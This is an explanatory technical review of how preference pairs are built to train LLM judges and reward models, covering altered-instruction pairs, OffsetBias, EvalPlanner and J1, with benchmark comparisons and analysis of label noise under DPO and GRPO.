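For a scorer that ignores the instruction, the average loss is smallest when the gap d between the two responses' scores is 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. A gap of 2 in either direction raises it to about 1.13. Training therefore pushes such a scorer toward giving both responses the same score, and only a scorer that uses the instruction can lower the loss further.

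The mirrored pair requires no new text, since the developer already has both instructions and both answers, but neither Park and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues at Meta describes adding it. Both projects vary the order of the responses, which discourages a judge from favoring one position. But the instruction and the preferred text stay the same, so a judge that ignores the instruction can still get both orders right. The random-prompt pairs of Liu, Xiong and colleagues are closer to mirrored pairs, because a response preferred under its own prompt can be rejected under another. The reversal is not exact, because the response is usually compared with different responses under the other prompt.

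The mirrored label can also be wrong when the original label is right, because y may satisfy the altered instruction even if y′ fails the original one. Suppose x asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with g, and x′ drops the letter condition. An ordinary goldfish poem fails x, but the poem written for x is also a good answer to x′, so neither answer to x′ is clearly better. If x′ instead requires every sentence to start with b, a poem that meets either instruction fails the other, and both labels are correct.

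A directly degraded response can also have a mirrored pair, but the instruction in that pair has to ask for a bad answer. Zeng and colleagues built a small extra test set of instructions that request unhelpful output, and it was difficult for judges. Few users make such requests. The claim that kookaburras are native to Korea is wrong under almost any ordinary instruction, so a judge can reject it without reading the instruction.

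### Reward models that largely ignore the prompt

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reward models neglect the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did well on standard benchmarks. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets and replaced each prompt with other prompts from the same dataset. The gaps between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses stayed centered on their original values.

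Their explanation is that ordinary training only requires a wider gap between the two responses in each pair. Most pairs appear under only one prompt, so a model can widen the gap from the responses alone. A weakness of the test is that two responses to an unrelated prompt have no obviously correct order, and preferring the better-written one is reasonable. The test shows that the prompt contributed little to the gap, but not how often this leads to a wrong choice.

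Results in mathematics are similar. When Xu and colleagues hid the problem from the reward model described in the first section, its average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. It fell by 1.0 points when they instead hid the first half of each solution. The model did slightly better without the problem on two of the four problem sets, including MATH500, where it scored 86.0% without the problem and 85.4% with it.

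Lu and colleagues tested whether a reward model can detect when a response strays from the question. For each good response, they made one longer version that stayed on topic and another that was equally polite and fluent but strayed slightly. On helpfulness prompts, an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, the same rate as guessing.

Lu and colleagues then trained a separate small model to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. A large reconstruction error suggests that the response has little to do with the prompt, and the researchers used this error to adjust the reward model's training. The resulting reward model preferred the on-topic version 64.2% of the time. Its score on Chat Hard rose from 63.4% to 68.9%, but its Safety score fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. The researchers had anticipated this problem,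 because a refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses an idea close to the mirrored pair. It starts with four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a prompt to suit each one. In an example about armed robbery, a short, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a request for an explanation at a community safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way for every prompt, so it could put the right one first for only one of the four. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent reward model, averaged 70.0 on the benchmark, ranging from 65.9 in Reasoning to 73.2 in Safety.

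Several reward models score above 95% on the off-target responses in RewardBench 2, so these findings do not mean that reward models cannot use the prompt. They seem to detect when a response clearly answers another request, but may miss a slight drift or a change in what the user prefers.

Mao and colleagues also trained a reward model on reversed pairs, but they did not write the responses for altered instructions. They took half of SHP, a public preference dataset, and added a copy of each pair with the label reversed and an extra sentence in the prompt. If the originally chosen response was longer, they used that sentence to ask for a response as short as possible. Otherwise, they asked for one as long as possible.

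A reward model with about 1 billion parameters averaged 46.4% on RewardBench after this training, compared with 52.0% after training on the original data alone. It had developed a strong preference for the responses that people had originally rejected. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the reversed pairs being easier to learn, because length alone determines their labels. When they prioritized examples in which the responses alone did not favor the right answer, the score recovered to 51.6%.

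A reversed label therefore does not ensure that a model learns to use the prompt well. But the result is weak evidence against mirrored pairs, because the reward model was tiny and barely did better than guessing even with the original data, and neither response was written for the new prompt. In a mirrored altered-instruction pair, each response is a real attempt at its own instruction, and length does not determine which is better.

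### The comparison at Meta

Wang and colleagues trained one judge on altered-instruction pairs and another on pairs whose rejected response came from a model prompted to answer the original instruction badly. The first judge scored 83.8 on RewardBench and the second 80.7, compared with 75.4 for the seed model. Prompting for bad answers gave about five-eighths of the improvement that altering the instruction did.

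The comparison used the same set of reasoning instructions and the same training procedure for both methods. The number of training examples may have differed, because rejection sampling may have removed more pairs from one set than from the other. Wang and colleagues do not say which round of training the scores come from, but 83.8 is close to their other scores for a single round.

The gap of 3.1 points is much larger than the variation among those single-round scores, but some of it may come from the makeup of the benchmark. Chat Hard makes up a quarter of the overall score, and about half of its pairs have off-target rejected responses. If the first judge did 25 points better on those pairs and no better on anything else, that would produce the whole gap. The paper gives only overall scores for this comparison, so we can't tell whether this happened.

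The choice of instructions mattered about as much as the method. In another of Meta's experiments, altering coding instructions led to a score of 79.4, slightly below the 80.7 from prompting for bad answers to reasoning instructions.

### What each kind of pair added in OffsetBias

Park and colleagues retrained their 8B judge without the off-target pairs, and then without the inserted-error pairs. They tested it on LLMBar, on HHH (a test of whether judges prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses) and on MT-Bench comparisons labeled by people and by GPT-4. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first row is a weighted average of the paper's scores for the parts of each test.

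| Training data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data only | 69.1 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Existing data and both kinds of new pair | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |
| The same without off-target pairs | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| The same without inserted-error pairs | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

Removing the off-target pairs lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 14.2 points but had almost no effect on HHH or MT-Bench. Removing the inserted-error pairs lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on LLMBar, 5.4 on HHH and 3.4 on MT-Bench. Park and colleagues conclude that off-target pairs mostly help with adversarial cases, while inserted errors improve judging more widely. They attribute the large effect on LLMBar to its GPTInst group, which was built in nearly the same way as the off-target pairs.

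Compared with using the existing data alone, adding only off-target pairs raised accuracy by 8.5 points on LLMBar and about one point on MT-Bench, but lowered it slightly on HHH. Adding only inserted errors raised accuracy by about four points each on HHH and MT-Bench but did not help on LLMBar. Adding both kinds of pair worked best. On LLMBar, inserted errors helped only when the training data also contained off-target pairs.

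The ablation kept the starting model and existing data fixed, but not the number of new pairs. Park and colleagues removed either 3,062 off-target pairs or 5,442 inserted-error pairs, and do not report replacing them. The losses were wider without the inserted-error pairs, perhaps partly because more data was removed. The amount of data removed cannot explain the result on LLMBar, where removing the smaller set hurt performance much more.

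The two kinds of pair also affected how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Without off-target pairs, this rate fell from 91.9% to 79.2% on LLMBar. Without inserted errors, it fell from 88.4% to 80.7% on MT-Bench. On HHH, it rose from 90.0% to 93.7% without inserted errors, even though accuracy fell there.

These results are compatible with Meta's. Wang and colleagues at Meta prompted for a bad response, whereas Park and colleagues specified the kind of error and checked that the response was wrong. Meta also used RewardBench, which contains many LLMBar pairs, and did not report HHH or MT-Bench scores for the judge trained on bad answers. Meta's experiment therefore does not show that altered instructions work better on everyday comparisons than carefully chosen errors do.

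### Choosing the error

A developer who degrades an answer directly can choose which mistake a judge should learn to detect. Pairs made by altering the instruction mainly teach the judge to recognize answers to the wrong request. In ordinary use, a model often answers the right request but gets a number wrong or misses one of the conditions, and a good judge has to catch these errors too.

In some recent work, researchers change good answers as little as possible. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, trained reward models using edits that each changed a single quality. With such small edits, most of the answer stays the same, so length and style are less likely to reveal which version is worse.

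In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made small edits to the work of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines. In their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, a judge compares two trajectories, or full records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. About 70% of the trajectories came from ordinary runs by different models, and the researchers created the rest by introducing faults.

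The researchers created some of these faults using fixed rules. They dropped or swapped one of the user's constraints, replaced one entity with another, introduced a plausible mistake in a number or budget, or had the agent repeat a failed tool call unchanged. For other faults, a language model made a small change to the agent's visible text in one of the best trajectories, leaving the recorded tool calls and results the same. Each edit was meant to introduce one weakness, such as continuing to follow a constraint that the user had since changed.

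Editing a trajectory so that the agent ignores a constraint is similar to altering the instruction. If a user asks for a hotel under $150 and the agent ignores the limit, its work resembles a good response to a request without the limit. But an edit can leave the rest of the trajectory unchanged, while an agent given an altered task would have to start again. Its tool calls might then differ from the beginning, so a judge could spot the wrong trajectory early.

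The labels in Plan-RewardBench depend on both the edits and later checks. Three language models scored each trajectory, and another check compared the two trajectories in each pair directly. The researchers discarded cases that remained unclear. Two people also judged 291 pairs independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across the four kinds of task, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is much more checking than Meta did for its altered-instruction pairs, and it requires capable judges from the start.

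Wang, Hu and colleagues used the pairs to test existing judges and reward models, all of which did much worse on long trajectories. They also propose using the method to create training data, but a difficult test does not show that training on the same kind of pair would produce a better judge.

Rubrics could help developers choose which constraint to drop. A rubric is a list of criteria for one instruction, such as naming the right station and giving the departure time. A developer could remove the departure time from a good answer and know which criterion it now failed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a judge on unedited responses sampled from models. Several leading models scored each response on each criterion, and the researchers used the median as the label.

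Their judge reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria in a held-out test, and they used it to reward a model that answers questions about images. The judge learned to check each criterion separately, but its training labels came from stronger models. Labels determined by the edits themselves would avoid that dependence if each edit reliably broke the intended criterion and nothing else.

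## 2025 onward: the same pairs in preference optimization and reinforcement learning

A developer can train one judge on both off-target responses and wrong answers to the original question. In January 2025, Saha and colleagues at Meta trained a judge called EvalPlanner this way. They reused 17,588 of the Self-Taught Evaluator's off-target pairs, which came from WildChat instructions, and added 4,141 pairs of solutions to competition mathematics problems. In May 2025, Whitehouse and colleagues, also at Meta, used the same data to train a judge called J1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a reward for each. Both groups changed how the judge learned from the off-target pairs but kept the recipe for making them, and neither used human preference labels.

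### Planning before judging

To make the mathematics pairs, Saha and colleagues had Mixtral write several solutions to each problem. A solution with the correct final answer became the chosen response, and one with a wrong final answer became the rejected response.

EvalPlanner's judgments begin with a plan for evaluating answers to the instruction. The judge then carries out the plan on the two responses and gives a verdict. If x is the instruction, a and b are the responses, z is the plan, e is its execution and y is the verdict, then

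P(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e P(z | x) × P(e | z, x, a, b) × P(y | e, z, x, a, b)

The factor P(z | x) leaves out the responses because the seed model writes the initial plans from the instruction alone. This suits off-target pairs because each plan lists what the user asked for, and a polished answer to a different request cannot influence it.

In one example, the instruction describes a pub called The Phoenix and asks only for its name and type. Response A also gives the location and price range, while response B gives only the name and type. The plan is to check for the two requested items, compare them with the text and look for anything extra. When the judge follows this plan, it faults both responses for not saying that the pub is French, then picks B because A added unrequested details.

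For each pair of responses, the procedure was as follows:

1. Sample five plans.
2. Carry out each plan eight times, four times with the responses in each order. This gives 40 judgments.
3. Separate the judgments whose verdict matches the label from those whose verdict contradicts it.
4. Match each judgment of one kind with judgments of the other kind that used the same plan and order.

If no judgment matched the label, the researchers dropped the pair.

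They then trained the judge with direct preference optimization (DPO). Let j⁺ be a judgment that matches the label and j⁻ one that contradicts it. Let π be the judge in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before this stage. Training reduces

−log σ(β [log(π(j⁺) / π₀(j⁺)) − log(π(j⁻) / π₀(j⁻))])

where σ is the same curve as in the reward model's formula and β controls how far the judge may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls when j⁺ becomes more probable relative to j⁻ than it was at the start. Unlike the Self-Taught Evaluator of the 2024 experiments, EvalPlanner therefore also learns which judgments to avoid.

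Saha and colleagues write that the judgments in a pair differ in both plan and execution, but their formula gives both judgments the same plan. If the plan is shared, its probability cancels out of the loss, and this stage directly trains only the execution and the verdict.

Training began with ordinary fine-tuning on one correct judgment for each of 5,000 instructions, half from each source. The researchers then ran a round of DPO on the same 5,000 pairs, and a second round on the remaining 17,000 or so, using new judgments from the improved judge.

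### How much the extra pairs and rounds helped

EvalPlanner raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's RewardBench score from 84.0 to 93.9. One round of DPO on 5,000 pairs produced most of the gain, bringing the score to 92.3, and one round on all 22,000 pairs reached only 92.5. Splitting the 22,000 pairs between two rounds gave the final 93.9, so new judgments from a better judge helped more than additional pairs did.

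Smaller experiments used 2,500 mathematics pairs and no off-target ones. Training the judge to give only a verdict raised the score from 84.0 to 86.2, and fine-tuning it on plans and executions as well raised it to 86.8. Adding DPO raised it to 90.5. The wrong judgments, which DPO uses and fine-tuning discards, therefore account for more than half of the improvement.

Sampling more judgments also raised the score, from 88.8 with three plans and four executions of each to 90.5 with five plans and eight executions. The fine-tuned judge scored 86.8 when plans could take any form, but 83.9, slightly below the seed model, when the researchers restricted plans to a list of criteria.

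### WildChat pairs against mathematics pairs

An appendix to the EvalPlanner paper compares judges trained on 2,500 pairs from each source. This comparison is the closest evidence on what the off-target pairs contribute. The table's overall score for the WildChat judge is the mean of its four category scores.

| Training pairs | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
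| None (seed model) | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| 2,500 mathematics | 90.5 | 98.6 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| 2,500 WildChat | 90.6 | 98.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| All 22,000, two rounds of DPO | 93.9 | 97.5 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 95.5 |

The two sources were equally good overall. The off-target pairs led to a score 3.1 points higher on Chat Hard, or about 14 of its 456 test pairs, and the mathematics pairs led to a score 4.1 points higher on Reasoning.

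More surprisingly, the mathematics pairs raised the Chat Hard score by 9.6 points, about three-quarters of the 12.7 points that the off-target pairs added, although none of the rejected solutions answers an altered instruction. In the 2024 experiments at Meta, pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems had left Chat Hard unchanged. The later experiment used a stronger seed model, harder problems and DPO, so the improvement could have several causes. But a large gain on Chat Hard evidently doesn't prove that a judge needed off-target pairs.

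The comparison also changes both the instructions and the rejected responses. WildChat instructions are everyday requests and the others are mathematics problems, so some of the 3.1 points may come from training on everyday requests rather than from the rejected responses.

Using both sources seems to help. The judge trained on 2,500 pairs of each kind scored 92.3 after one round of DPO, nearly two points more than judges trained on either source alone. It had twice as much data, but adding another 17,000 pairs in the same round raised the score by only 0.2 points, so the variety of pairs probably mattered more than their number.

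### Turning open-ended requests into questions with an answer

Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics because a program can check the final answer, which it cannot do in the same way for a poem or a piece of advice. But if a developer has one response to a request for advice and another to an altered version of that request, the developer knows which response better fits the original and can label the pair accordingly. The program then only has to compare the judge's choice, A or B, with the label.

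Because the way each pair is built determines which answer is labeled better, developers can train judges on open-ended requests and mathematics problems with the same kind of reward. But the reward is only as accurate as the label, and like rejection sampling, it does not measure the quality of the judge's reasoning.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, which contains an instruction and two responses, the current judge writes five judgments. Each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each reward with the others in its group. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, give the formula for this comparison, called the advantage:

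Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

Training makes the tokens in judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those in judgments with a negative advantage less likely, and limits the size of each change. If three of five verdicts match the label, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each matching judgment has an advantage of about 0.8, and each of the others has about −1.2. If all five match or none do, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that group.

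EvalPlanner's training judgments came from two fixed batches. J1 writes new ones throughout training, so it always practices on the mistakes it currently makes.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a negative reward for a wrong verdict, and the 8B judge's RewardBench score fell from 85.7 to 85.4. In theory, this change should make no difference, because when rewards have only two possible values, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whatever those values are. The gap is therefore probably noise, and other gaps of this size in their experiments deserve little weight. An example is J1's score of 85.8 with a prompt that asked for an EvalPlanner-style plan.

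### Rewarding consistency

J1 put both orders of every pair in the same training batch. In a stricter variant, a judgment received a reward of 1 only if the judge was also right with the responses switched. For the 8B judge, the stricter reward raised position-consistent accuracy on a test of checkable answers from 39.1% to 43.9%. The paper's main J1 scores come from the ordinary reward.

Another way to remove position bias is to score one response at a time. For this version of J1, Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair into two prompts, each with the instruction and one response. The judge scores each response from 0 to 10, and the reward is 1 if the chosen response gets the higher score.

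The label does not specify either score, so scores of 9 and 8 get the same reward as 9 and 2. Pairs alone can therefore train such a judge, and no one has to decide how many points a response deserves. The judge also cannot compare the off-target response with the chosen one, so to give it a low score, it has to check the response against the instruction or find some cue in its wording.

A judge of this kind can still give both responses the same score. The 8B version did so on about 9% of pairs in the test of checkable answers. In a later version of the paper, Whitehouse and colleagues added a 32B judge trained on both tasks together, again with only synthetic data. They report in their poster that this combined training worked better than training on either task alone.

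### What a wrong label does under GRPO

If a pair is mislabeled and the judge sides with the wrong label 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that all five judgments will contradict that label and earn 0. The bad pair then does no harm in that round of sampling.

The most likely alternative, at 33%, is that exactly one judgment matches the wrong label. The mean reward is then 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The mistaken judgment gets an advantage of 2, and the four correct ones get −0.5 each. In general, if a share p of the judgments match the label, each match gets an advantage of √((1 − p) / p), so training reinforces rarer matches more strongly.

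Rejection sampling would also have reinforced the mistaken judgment, but GRPO makes the sound judgments less likely as well. The damage can build up if training repeats the pair. Once the judge agrees with the wrong label 20% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of a group with mixed rewards rises from 41% to 67%. Correctly labeled pairs counteract this if the same sound reasoning earns a reward on them.

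EvalPlanner's method is more vulnerable to wrong labels at the sampling stage because it collects 40 judgments of each pair. If each judgment has a 10% chance of agreeing with a wrong label, at least one will do so 98.5% of the time. DPO then trains the model to prefer that judgment over sound judgments of the same pair.

The stricter reward for consistency gives some protection against reinforcing mistakes. If a mistake has a 10% chance in each order and the two are independent, the judge makes it in both orders only 1% of the time. A group of five then has about a 5% chance of containing a reinforced mistake. The stricter reward helps most with mistakes that depend on position, since a judge that prefers the chosen response for repeating the user's words will usually do so in both orders.

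Near-paraphrases remain the worst case, because a judge that picks each response half the time produces mixed rewards in 94% of groups.

Choosing pairs for their usefulness to GRPO could add to this problem. Chu and colleagues train a model to answer questions and keep the questions on which its rewards vary most, because a larger spread guarantees more expected improvement. If the same rule were used to choose a judge's training pairs, it would select hard pairs with correct labels, but also pairs in which neither answer is really better.

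### J1 on RewardBench

The table gives RewardBench scores for both methods at two model sizes. The 70B judges started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a newer seed model than the one used for EvalPlanner's score of 93.9.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B seed model | 69.5 | 92.7 | 46.1 | 64.4 | 74.7 |
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 83.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 79.3 |
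| J1, 8B | 85.7 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| 70B seed model | 85.4 | 96.9 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 89.6 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 93.8 | 97.7 | 89.5 | 91.7 | 96.1 |
| J1, 70B | 93.3 | 96.1 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 |

After training, the 8B judge scored slightly higher than the untrained 70B model. It had started below chance on Chat Hard and gained 34 points there. As with the Self-Taught Evaluator, Chat Hard and Safety improved most and Chat barely changed. Reasoning now improved as well, by 9.2 points for the 8B judge and 5.3 for the 70B judge, probably because of the mathematics pairs.

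Reinforcement learning had no advantage over DPO on this benchmark at 70B. At 8B, J1 led EvalPlanner by 2.7 points, mainly because EvalPlanner had lost seven points on Chat. EvalPlanner was still ahead on Chat Hard, so its 8B judge, like the OffsetBias reward model, may have learned to penalize attractive answers too much.

J1's scores may also be slightly too high, because Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to decide which version of each judge to keep. Saha and colleagues made that choice with 300 pairs held out from their own data.

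### Where later judges get their wrong answers

Meta's follow-up to J1, *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, uses reinforcement learning to train the judge to evaluate responses from the model it will later supervise. The judge's verdicts then serve as rewards for that model. The full paper, *LM as RM*, reports that training the judge this way worked better than training it on other models' responses or prompting GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, to act as judge. Off-target responses from Mixtral are a poor substitute for the supervised model's own responses because they do not contain that model's mistakes.

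Another group at Meta dropped altered instructions when it moved to judges of answers about images. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the model change details in its own longer answers. In one example, a downtown area with skyscrapers of 40 to 50 stories became a quiet suburb with buildings of 10 to 15. A judge can detect this change only by looking at the picture. For questions with short answers, they took the model's most common answer as chosen and a different one as rejected, so the label is wrong whenever the most common answer is wrong. They kept a pair only if the judge got it right with the answers shown in both orders. Over four rounds, an 11B judge's average score on one image benchmark rose from 38% to 54%.

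Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, also keep the original request. They start with a response already labeled as meeting or failing one criterion, such as being free of hallucinations, and have DeepSeek-V3.2 answer the same request with a response that should get the opposite label. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, checks the pair in both orders. Adding these pairs to the training data for 8B judges that score one response at a time raised their average F1 over six criteria from 87.9 to 90.4. Unlike Meta's filter, this check does not depend on the judge being trained, but the method needs labeled responses and a capable checker.

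Other labels assigned by construction depend on which model wrote the response. Chu and colleagues train one model to invent hard tasks and another to solve them, then label the solver's answer as better than the inventor's. They also label an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task as better than one written in a single attempt. These labels are right only on average, since a rejected response can be the better one. Still, with a judge trained on them, the solver kept improving for at least ten rounds, while competing methods got worse after two.

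Some developers have gone back to human labels. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) trains the judge on human preferences, each explained in a sentence or two. *VA-Judger* (2026), a judge of videos with sound, learns from human preferences, first on pairs with an obvious winner and then on closer ones.

Altered instructions are still used in image generation. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) changes one detail of a prompt, such as a black motorcycle to a purple one. It generates images from the original and altered prompts with the same random seed, which helps keep the rest of the picture alike, and uses the image from the altered prompt as the rejected response. A reward model trained on these pairs agreed with the labels of an image benchmark 56.0% of the time. When the rejected images came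 from unrelated prompts and different seeds, agreement was 52.7%, no better than always giving the more common label.

The same study compared training on altered prompts with training on the image generator's own mistakes. The reward models picked the best of 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, where a random choice satisfied an automatic checker 76.5% of the time. Training on altered prompts raised this rate by 2.5 points, while training on about 3,000 pairs of the generator's own images, one that passed the checker and one that failed, raised it by 5.4 points.

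## What judges trained this way get better at, and what they do not

On RewardBench, judges trained on altered instructions improved most in Chat Hard, but about half of the test pairs there resemble their training data, so other tests are a better measure of what they learned. On those tests, the judges clearly improved at ignoring misleading style but hardly improved at predicting which chatbot's answer people would vote for. They became much better at checking constraints only with the training methods of 2025.

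### The overlap with Chat Hard

Lambert and colleagues put Chat Hard together from six sets of pairs, five of them from LLMBar.

| Part of Chat Hard | Pairs | Rejected response answers a different instruction |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, similar ratings | 37 | No |
| LLMBar, Natural | 100 | No |
| LLMBar, Neighbor | 134 | Yes |
| LLMBar, GPTInst | 92 | Yes |
| LLMBar, GPTOut | 47 | No |
| LLMBar, Manual | 46 | Not by design |

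The Neighbor and GPTInst groups together contain 226 pairs, or 49.6% of the Chat Hard category. They make up only 7.6% of RewardBench's pairs, but Chat Hard is a quarter of the overall score, so these pairs account for 12.4 of its 100 points.

The training and test pairs overlap only in how they are built. In both, the rejected response is a good answer to a similar instruction. The test items themselves did not leak into training. The Self-Taught Evaluator trained on instructions from WildChat, while LLMBar's come from other datasets, and different models wrote the responses. Still, a judge that has practiced spotting this kind of rejected response has an advantage on LLMBar over an equally good judge that has practiced something else.

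The overlap can explain at most about half of the Self-Taught Evaluator's gain on RewardBench. The improvement in Chat Hard contributed 6.3 of the 12.3 points gained overall. Most of the rest came from Safety, which contains no LLMBar pairs.

The gain in Chat Hard has two possible explanations. The judge may have learned to check responses against the request in general, which should also help it notice a missed constraint or an unanswered part of a question. Or it may have learned only to recognize fluent answers to a similar but different question. Tests in which both responses attempt the right request can help distinguish these explanations.

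### Gains on Chat Hard without judge training

A developer can raise a model's Chat Hard score considerably without training it. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models as judges with a prompt from LLMBar that has the judge name the better response directly, following a few rules against common biases. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the Self-Taught Evaluator's seed model, correctly judged 72.7% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 87.0% of its natural pairs.

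Those pairs make up all of Chat Hard except the 37 from MT-Bench. With this prompt, the seed model would score between about 70% on Chat Hard, if it got all 37 wrong, and 78%, if it got them all right. With RewardBench's standard prompt it scored 58.9%, and one round of training on altered instructions raised that to 69.0%, so the better prompt alone improves the score at least as much as the first round of training did.

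The standard prompt lists depth, creativity and level of detail among the qualities to consider, and LLMBar's off-target responses tend to look strong on all three. Training may partly have taught the judge to put the instruction ahead of these qualities despite the prompt. Later rounds brought further gains, and the final judge scored 84.2%.

The choice of prompt also involves a trade-off. GPT-4o got 84.5% of the adversarial pairs right with the LLMBar prompt but only 70.2% with the prompt from AlpacaEval, a popular chatbot leaderboard. On MT-Bench, it agreed with human preferences 83.7% of the time with AlpacaEval's prompt and 79.8% with LLMBar's. The reward model trained on OffsetBias showed a similar trade-off, gaining on Chat Hard and losing a little on ordinary chat.

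Reasoning before the verdict also helps. When Jayarao and colleagues enabled reasoning in Qwen3 4B, its Chat Hard score rose by almost 19 points. Reasoning corrected a wrong verdict on 22.5% of the pairs and made a correct one wrong on 4.0%, and it used 1.9 times as much computation. Putting seven labeled examples in the prompt instead raised the score by nine points. The smallest model in the study, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained little from either method and stayed below 50%.

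### The Self-Taught Evaluator on other tests

Wang and colleagues tested their judge on two sets of human preferences. On one of them, MT-Bench, its agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, excluding ties. The whole gain came in the first of five rounds of training. GPT-4 scored 79.1%, so there may have been little room for improvement.

On MT-Bench, agreement rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding, but fell from 78.8% to 75.2% on role-play and from 85.1% to 83.8% on extracting information from a text. The drop on extraction is surprising, because the user specifies exactly what to find, and a judge that had learned to check requests carefully should do well at that. But the scores for individual tasks moved by several points from one round to the next, so these differences are weak evidence.

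The gain was larger on the HelpSteer2 validation set, where average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. This result favors the general explanation, because the two responses in each pair answer the same prompt. Accuracy also kept rising until the fourth round, which is consistent with the judge learning something broader than the right format for a judgment.

Position-consistent accuracy rose less, from 56.5% to 60.6%. Average accuracy gives half credit when the judge gets a pair right in only one order, so the two measures imply that the verdict changed with the order on slightly more pairs after training, about 21% compared with 18% before. Some of these verdict changes are random because the researchers sampled the judgments, but training evidently did not make the judge more consistent here.

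Saha and colleagues later tested the Self-Taught Evaluator on three harder benchmarks. They list its RewardBench score as 90.0, higher than any score in the 2024 paper, so they probably used the version that Meta released in October 2024. They compared it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the 2024 experiments started from Llama 3, so the differences between the two models may not show exactly what training added.

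The table gives position-consistent accuracy in percent. A judge that guesses separately in each order scores 25%.

| Benchmark | What the judge has to do | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Self-Taught Evaluator | EvalPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Notice small differences in content despite differences in style | 64.9 | 73.6 | 80.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | Find the response that meets every constraint | 44.4 | 46.8 | 56.6 |
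| JudgeBench | Find the correct answer to a difficult question | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.9 |

The Self-Taught Evaluator outscored Llama on RM-Bench by about nine points on the hard part, where detailed, well-formatted responses can mislead a judge, and by seven points on the easy part. Few of these pairs require the judge to spot an answer to the wrong request, so the result suggests that the judge had learned to give less weight to style in general. One would expect this from training on pairs in which both responses are equally polished.

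FollowBenchEval is the most direct test of whether a judge checks a response against the request. It has 205 instructions with up to five levels of constraints, such as a limit on the number of words. Each instruction comes with two responses from the same model, only one of which meets every constraint, so differences in style are little help in choosing between them. The Self-Taught Evaluator got only five more pairs right than Llama. It did better at the third level of difficulty (51.3% vs. 35.9%) but worse at the fifth (36.4% vs. 42.4%). If it had learned a general habit of checking responses against requests, its lead should have been larger.

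JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers by GPT-4o to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Both answers in a pair address the question, so a judge has to find a mistake in the working. The Self-Taught Evaluator got seven fewer pairs right than Llama and was furthest behind in coding. It had also gained little in RewardBench's Reasoning category, where a judge likewise has to find a mistake in the working.

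### EvalPlanner and J1

EvalPlanner was trained on the same off-target pairs, and it beat Llama by 12 points on FollowBenchEval. The off-target pairs may be able to teach a judge to check constraints when the training method is better, or the gain may come from something else in the training, such as the plan EvalPlanner writes for each instruction, which should help it keep track of every constraint.

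Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 on the same three benchmarks and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. PPE Preference contains about 10,200 human votes comparing chatbots' answers, in more than 121 languages. PPE Correctness contains about 12,700 pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers.

The next table compares the 70B judges with their seed model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The "Reasoning model" column shows a version of Llama that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained on 800,000 examples of long reasoning from its R1 model. This version of Llama had no special training as a judge.

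| Benchmark | Seed model | Reasoning model | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 65.9 | 66.1 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 71.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 46.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 54.6 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

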